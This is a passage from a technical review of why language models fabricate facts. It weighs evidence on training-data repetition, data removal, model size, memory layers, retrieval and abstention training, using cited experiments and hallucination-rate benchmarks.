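In a linear model, repeating a training example has no effect on the final fit. Each example adds one equation that an exact fit must satisfy, and a copy adds the same equation, so the exact fits stay the same, including the one with the smallest norm. The maximum-margin solution doesn't change either, because a copy has the same margin as the original. If implicit regularization works by choosing among exact fits, repetition should not change what a model fabricates.

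Repetition helps when training stops short of an exact fit. In the birthday example with strong weight decay, showing a birthday ten times instead of once raised the probability of the correct date from 9% to 50%. Theories of limited memory also predict that models recall repeated facts better but other facts worse.

The calibration argument gives another reason to expect repetition to affect fabrication. A model trained on repeated copies of some facts will generate those facts more often than they occur in the source, so it will be miscalibrated. Miscalibration lowers the guaranteed minimum rate of fabrication, but the actual rate may not fall.

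### Repeating a few biographies

Miao and Kearns tested the calibration argument in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, starting with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. They trained these models on 10,000 records from a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the monofact rate by drawing some records far more often than others. As that rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

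A model can recombine real parts into plausible filler without implicit regularization. A bigram model, for example, only counts pairs, so it has no optimizer and no bias toward small weights. It predicts a film's genre from the director's name alone, so it can still give one film the genre of another by the same director.

They then counted each pair twice in some of the records. Doing this for 312 of the 5,000 records (about 6%) halved the false share in some cases. Doing it for all of them had no effect, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged.

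Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small pretrained transformers on invented biographies with seven attributes, at monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and fabricated less when the monofact rate was low. However, every dataset had the same number of examples, so a dataset with fewer one-off biographies also described fewer people, which gave the models less to learn and more chances to learn it.

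The main experiment kept the monofact rate at about 28%. Two thirds of the way through training T5-Small, the researchers repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while the share of biographies generated without a prompt that were false fell by about 40%.

Much of this fall could occur because the model writes more often about the people whose biographies were repeated. If 5 out of every 100 biographies appear ten times and the rest appear once, the repeated ones make up 50 of 145 training examples, or 34%. Suppose the model generates biographies in these proportions and gets the repeated ones right. The other biographies then shrink from 95% to 66% of its output, which removes about 31% of the false ones even if the model has learned nothing more about the other people.

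The results for prompted questions support this reading. When the researchers asked for details about a particular person, the error rate fell slightly after the repetition began, then returned to about its earlier level. Without repetition, the error rate kept falling slowly. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may generate the repeated facts too readily. Chatbot users choose whom they ask about, so the 40% figure probably overstates the benefit.

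The effect also depended on the architecture. GPT-2, like the models behind most current chatbots, is a decoder-only transformer, which predicts each token from the ones before it. T5 has a separate part that reads the whole input first. In two GPT-2 models, repeating examples late in training increased fabrication, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. In the T5 models, early repetition left the final fabrication rate unchanged. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the models.

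Miao and Kearns suggest that repeating only the facts that appear once would work better than choosing at random, but they did not test this. A test would be more useful if it also measured prompted answers about the people whose biographies were not repeated.

### When repeated text does harm

*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found that repetition can make a model much worse overall. Its models trained on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique. When 10% of the tokens were copies of a small subset, an 800-million-parameter model did worst if that subset was 0.1% of the data, repeated 100 times. Its loss on new text was then nearly as high as that of a model less than half its size.

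An intermediate number of repetitions did the most damage, at about the point where the model's loss on the repeated text approached zero. This pattern resembles double descent. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that memorizing the repeated text took up a large part of the model's capacity.

A rough calculation makes this plausible. The repeated subset contained 100 million tokens. If general patterns left 4 bits per token unexplained, storing the subset exactly would take 400 million bits. That is a seventh of the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, but half of it at 1 bit per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts seen 100 times.

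Repeated training text did the most damage to copying, which the researchers tested with a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times in the prompt. When repeated text made up 3% of the training tokens, it hurt copying, at worst, as much as making the model three times smaller, compared with 1.15 times smaller for ordinary loss.

Later work suggests that the best amount of repetition depends on the model and on what is repeated. In Wang and Kanamori's experiments, larger models did best with fewer repeats. But Allen-Zhu and Li, using biographies that varied in wording, found that models stored twice as much after 1,000 exposures to each fact as after 100. Repeating a fact in different sentences makes a model less likely to use capacity on the exact text. None of these experiments counted fabrications, so the harm that Hernandez and colleagues found does not contradict the benefit that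 Miao and Kearns found.

### Removing other text

Instead of repeating facts, developers can remove text that competes with them. The exact-fit theory gives no general reason for this to help, because a model with spare capacity can store both the facts and the other text. But the limited-memory account predicts a large benefit. For example, removing half of the arbitrary facts could raise the memory for each remaining one from 5 bits to 10, which would divide the minimum false acceptance rate by 32.

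But the model no longer knows the facts the developer removed, and it will fabricate when asked about them unless it abstains or looks them up. Removing facts can therefore make a model more reliable about the remaining ones but less reliable overall. Removing junk avoids this problem. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with junk text suggest that cleaning the data could help, but the experiments measured how much knowledge the models stored, not how often they gave false answers.

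### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can give fewer wrong answers by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer when it would otherwise guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures the two separately. It has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, medicine and software. Models answer without search, under a prompt stating that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

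A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. Partly correct means accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 where the answer is 24.8. The test's hallucination rate is

wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Multiplying this rate by 1 minus the model's accuracy gives the share of all questions that it got wrong. For example, a model with 40% accuracy and a 60% hallucination rate gets 36% of all questions wrong. This would fall to 12% if the model doubled its accuracy at the same hallucination rate, or if it cut its hallucination rate to 20% at the same accuracy. In the second case, the model would leave almost half of the questions unanswered.

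The table shows results from late 2025, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest accuracy of these four models but also gave the fewest wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published parameter counts, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently guess less. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), for example, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

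Current models know much more, but their tendency to guess still varies widely. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the latest edition of Artificial Analysis' test, gives Gemini 4 Argon a hallucination rate of 4%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, even though only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate.

Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable answers about 12% wrong. Those wrong answers are part of the 21% it fails to answer correctly, so its hallucination rate must be around 57%. Fable, the most knowledgeable model on the test, therefore has about the same hallucination rate as GPT-6.2 Astra.

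Some of the lowest rates belong to very small models. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, so it gets at most about 8% of all the questions wrong, fewer than Fable does. An earlier set of *AA-Omniscience* results from Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B as lowest, at 1%. A low rate means little without the model's accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

A model can get a good net score through either high accuracy or infrequent guessing. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest on the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Its hallucination rate was only 4% at medium effort. Claude Fable 5.2 later took first place with greater knowledge but far more guessing.

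The rate is also an imperfect way to compare models, because it depends on which questions each model failed, and a more knowledgeable model fails a harder set. Models may guess more or less often on harder questions. The differences between 4% and 59% are too large for this to plausibly explain, but a gap of a few points between two models may mean nothing.

These results favor the view that guessing depends mainly on how developers train models to respond. A larger memory explains why one model recalls more facts than another, but not why Gemini 4 Argon usually abstains when it lacks the answer and GPT-6.2 Astra usually doesn't. The exact-fit theory, in which even a larger model has no information about facts missing from the training data, doesn't explain this difference either.

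### How size protects rare knowledge

Larger models may know more because their training updates interfere less with one another. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang and colleagues argue that a small model learns a little from each rare example and then loses it, because updates for common tasks change the same parameters before the next rare example arrives.

Suppose each appearance of a fact adds one unit to its stored strength, and a fraction r of the total survives until the next appearance. After many appearances, the strength just after each one levels off at 1/(1 − r). This limit is 10 if 90% survives but only about 1.1 if 10% survives, however long training continues.

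Researchers tested the effect of spacing rare examples further apart without changing their number. For example, a model might see one in every batch of training data, or 100 in every hundredth batch. In simple networks, longer gaps harmed narrow models far more than wide ones. In OLMo language models trained on ordinary text, longer gaps also worsened performance on an added task.

The researchers then looked at the neurons that OLMo models used for this task and compared the update that would improve performance on it with the update from ordinary text. They used cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions. The similarity averaged 0.10 and fluctuated widely in a 20-million-parameter model, but it was almost exactly 0 in a billion-parameter model, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what the larger model had learned.

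This supports interference as a cause of lost knowledge. However, the added tasks followed rules, such as putting 100 tokens in order, and the study did not count fabrications. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model a task more often may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model. For facts, that would mean repeating them, which has the drawbacks described above.

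A much smaller experiment points to a possible disadvantage of model size. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained tiny transformers to add and subtract single digits, leaving out the four calculations that involve both 5 and 7. They also trained models on the capitals of 50 places.

| Parameters (arithmetic / capitals) | Left-out calculations, correct attempts | Capitals recalled |
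|---|---|---|
| 1,460 / 1,930 | 40 of 40 | 8% |
| 5,260 / 6,220 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 / 21,840 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million / 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% |

The larger models stored the facts but gave wrong answers to calculations that followed a rule. This fits poorly with the claim that training prefers a simple fit whenever a model has capacity to spare. The smallest model probably had little spare capacity, which may have forced it to find a rule. Storing 196 answers separately would take up to about 940 bits, and its 1,460 parameters hold about 1,150 bits at the rate Song and Ye measured in similarly tiny models.

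The evidence is thin, because the 40 attempts covered only four calculations. Barron and White also reported each model's results from the point in training where it scored best on a test that included those four calculations. When they gave the smallest model numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right. They suggest that the conflict between facts and rules may contribute to hallucination, but they did not test what models output about facts that were not in their training data.

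### Memory layers

Other proposals change where a model stores its facts. A memory layer is a large table of keys and values inside the network. For each token, the model looks up only the few keys that match best, so it can store more without doing much more calculation.

Each explanation of fabrication gives a reason to expect some benefit. More storage leaves more bits per fact, which should reduce false acceptances. Storing facts as separate entries should cause less interference than storing them in one matrix. It should also weaken the pressure toward shared patterns, much as the combined matrix did in the one-layer model. This might prevent some invented associations, but it would also prevent valid inferences.

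A memory layer could still produce a confident fabrication for an unfamiliar name. In the example with the two Marias, Jonas Keller's key has an overlap of 0.6 with Maria Keller's and 0.2 with Maria Lind's. If the layer multiplies overlaps by 10 and converts them to weights with exponentials, as attention does, Maria Keller's entry gets e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of Maria Lind's, and the layer returns Oslo with 98% of the weight. It always returns something because it divides all its weight among stored entries.

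The design does make fabrication easier to fix. A stored name has an overlap of 1 with its own key, so a layer that ignored every match below 0.9 would recall both Marias and return nothing for Jonas. A real model's keys would separate less cleanly, since the same person can appear under several spellings. A limited search found no study that counted fabrications in otherwise similar models with and without memory layers.

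### Looking facts up

Retrieval keeps facts outside the network. Software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt, so the model can copy a birthday it never stored. This avoids the memory limit and the monofact bound, as long as the search finds the right document and the model uses it.

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, models confused similar scientists far less often when the prompt included both profiles, with an error rate of at most 3.4%. The researchers supplied the right profiles, so this figure doesn't include errors a system might make when searching for them.

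Retrieval works best in a model that also abstains, because when a search fails, the model may still guess at answers its memory does not contain. Suppose a search succeeds for 90% of questions, and the model answers 3% of those wrongly. For the other 10%, it relies on memory that does not contain the answer. If it guesses wrongly on 59% of these remaining questions, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 59%, or 8.6%. If it guesses wrongly on only 4% of them, the overall rate is 3.1%.

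Stored knowledge remains useful even when a model can search. Artificial Analysis describes a model that searches for "Multi Client Persistence" when a question about "MCP" clearly refers to the Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't recognize the topic may retrieve the wrong documents and base its answer on them. Jackson and colleagues add that a model that poorly estimates the limits of its stored knowledge may not search when it needs to.

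Using a retrieved fact also depends on copying from the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues found that repeated training text damaged copying more than it damaged ordinary prediction, so repeating facts to improve recall might make a model worse at using retrieved documents. They did not test retrieval, so a developer who repeats facts should check for this effect.

### Training models to abstain

Judging by the shared-feature example, a preference for simple fits should make abstention easy to teach. Suppose we train the model on ten people. For five of them the answer is a different birthday each, and for the other five it is "I don't know". For a new person, "I don't know" scores 5/11 because five people share that answer, while each birthday scores only 1/11. Learning to abstain doesn't stop the model from recalling all five birthdays exactly.

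Experiments confirm the first part of the prediction but not the second. The fine-tuned Llama 2 extended "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, but PaLM 2-S lost some correct answers when Gekhman and colleagues taught it to abstain. A real model cannot separate the questions it can answer from those it can't as cleanly as the linear model can.

The table compares that result with the result of the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested, which needs no training but also replaces some answers with abstentions. All figures are percentage points of the questions asked.

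| Method and model | Wrong answers avoided | Correct answers lost | Extra refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, PaLM 2-S | 35 | 7 | 42 |
| Check, GPT-5 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| Check, Grok 4 | 32 | 13 | 45 |
| Check, Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| Check, Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 3 | 13 |

We can divide the correct answers lost by the wrong answers avoided to find how harmful a wrong answer must be for the trade to be worthwhile. For PaLM 2-S, a wrong answer must do more than a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figure is just over a half. In medicine or law, either trade would usually be worthwhile, but a user who can check answers easily might prefer to see the guesses.

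Newer models can guess less without giving fewer correct answers overall. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Because these are different models, the newer one may have withheld some correct answers but made up for them by knowing more. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% does not necessarily mean that guessing has increased again, because it comes from the later edition of the test, which left out questions that had become too easy.

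### Predictions and results

In the table below, a test is direct if researchers made the change and counted false answers or statements. It is indirect if they measured something related, or if the models also differed in other ways. A test is missing if a limited search found neither kind.

| Change | Implicit regularization predicts | Rival accounts predict | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
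| Repeat some examples | No change among exact fits | Better recall of repeated facts; a lower minimum rate of fabrication | Fewer false statements in free generation, little change in prompted answers | Direct |
| Remove junk text | No general benefit with spare capacity | More memory for facts | Models stored more facts | Indirect |
| Build a larger model | No new information about unseen facts | More stored facts, less interference | More correct answers, but no consistent fall in guessing | Indirect |
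| Reduce weight decay in pretraining | Fewer errors about rare facts | More stored facts if regularization uses up memory | No count of fabrications | Missing |
| Train with less privacy noise | Fewer errors about rare facts, if privacy acts like regularization | Fewer errors, because noise destroys stored facts | Fewer unsupported claims | Indirect |
| Change the optimizer | Different wrong answers | Little change in the rate for unseen facts | Muon learned rare facts better than Adam | Indirect |
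| Combine two factorized matrices | Fewer invented associations and fewer valid inferences | No change in how many facts are missing | Both kinds of inference disappeared | Direct, in a one-layer model |
| Use self-distillation | No benefit from smaller weight changes alone | Less interference with old facts | Much less forgetting | Direct for old facts, indirect for unseen ones |
| Add memory layers | Fewer shared associations | More memory, less interference | No count of fabrications | Missing |
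| Supply facts in the prompt | No specific prediction | Far fewer errors if the text is relevant | At most 3.4% errors with the right profiles | Direct for reading, missing for search |
| Train the model to abstain | "I don't know" spreads to unfamiliar questions | Fewer wrong answers, with some correct ones lost | Wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, correct ones from 43% to 36% | Direct |
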